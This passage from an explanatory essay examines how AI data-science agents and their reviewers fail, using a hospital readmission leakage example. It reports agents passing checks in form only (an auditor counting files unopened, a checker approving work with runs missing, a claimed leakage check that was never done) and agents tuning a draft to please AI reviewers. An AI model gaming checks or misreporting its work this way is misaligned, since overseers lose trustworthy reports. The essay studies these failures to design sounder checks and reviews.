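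Sun and colleagues also describe how a problem can be missed because it is part of neither of two agents' jobs. Making one agent responsible for leakage would close one such gap, but that agent might still have nobody to ask about the appointment dates. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists missing clarification as one of four unsolved problems in designing harnesses for data work.

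### Can an agent pass a check without doing it?

AGON's auditor counted the results files without opening them, so it did its job in form only. Claude Fable 5's completion checker approved work with four runs missing. If an instruction says "check for leakage", an agent can respond with a paragraph saying it found none.

One option is to require a result that the agent can't produce without examining the data. For the readmission table, the harness could require the agent to report, for every column, the percentage of entries filled in among patients who returned and among those who didn't. If clerks had entered appointment dates for 1,000 of the 6,000 returning patients and none of the other 44,000, the report would show 17% and 0% for that column.

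Those numbers would also explain the improvement in AUC. A returning patient with a date would always rank above a patient who didn't return, and the other five sixths of returning patients would rank as well as before, which gives 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.70 = 0.75. The harness can calculate the shares in seconds, so the agent can't skip the step. Someone still has to find out why the column is empty for every patient who stayed well, but they now have a specific question to ask the clerks.

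This answer only works if somebody thinks of the right table to ask for. Zhou and colleagues point out that a repair is usually tied to one dataset's columns and layout, which makes it hard to reuse. A team could add a requirement after every mistake, but it would end up with a long list of items, most of which don't apply to the current project.

A team can also plant faults to find out whether a check works. Suppose it adds a leaking column to 20 projects and the agent catches all 20. The agent might still miss up to 14% of such leaks, since an agent with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team should also include clean projects to count false alarms. Running these tests mostly takes time from people who know what realistic faults look like.

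### Would the reviewer miss the same things?

A reviewer built on the same kind of language model as the author may overlook the same faults. Suppose the author leaves 20 faults and a reviewer normally misses 30% of them. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the author's, about six faults will remain. But if neither model can recognise ten of the faults, those ten will remain, along with about three of the others. Adding a second reviewer with the same blind spot would still leave about 11 faults, so it would cost as much to run as the first but remove only about two more.

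Some evidence suggests that models share such blind spots. Sun and colleagues describe a draft paper that agents had revised to satisfy AI reviewers. Reviewers built on models from several companies gave it high scores, but human readers immediately found its abstract absurd. The abstract began, "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted". This is one draft, and its fault was in the writing, so it doesn't show how often different models miss the same leak.

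A reviewer may also be poor at judging how much to trust an analysis, even when it can read all the code. Rewolinski and colleagues had a second agent, using the same model as the first, estimate how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a more positive answer. On real data, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the actual results, where 1 would mean it had ranked the analyses perfectly. On shuffled data the correlation was 0.18, so the reviewer was least useful where a wrong positive answer was most likely.

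Still, a similar model can help if the author's mistake came from its situation rather than a lack of knowledge, as the case of the fresh model that opened AGON's results files suggests. Using a model from another company may also remove some shared faults. At AGON's most important steps, two models score the work independently so that neither influences the other.

Human reviewers have shared blind spots too. Two critiques of the 2016 civil-war paper both missed its leak. A program that counts missing values by outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, but whoever writes it must first suspect that missing values might matter.
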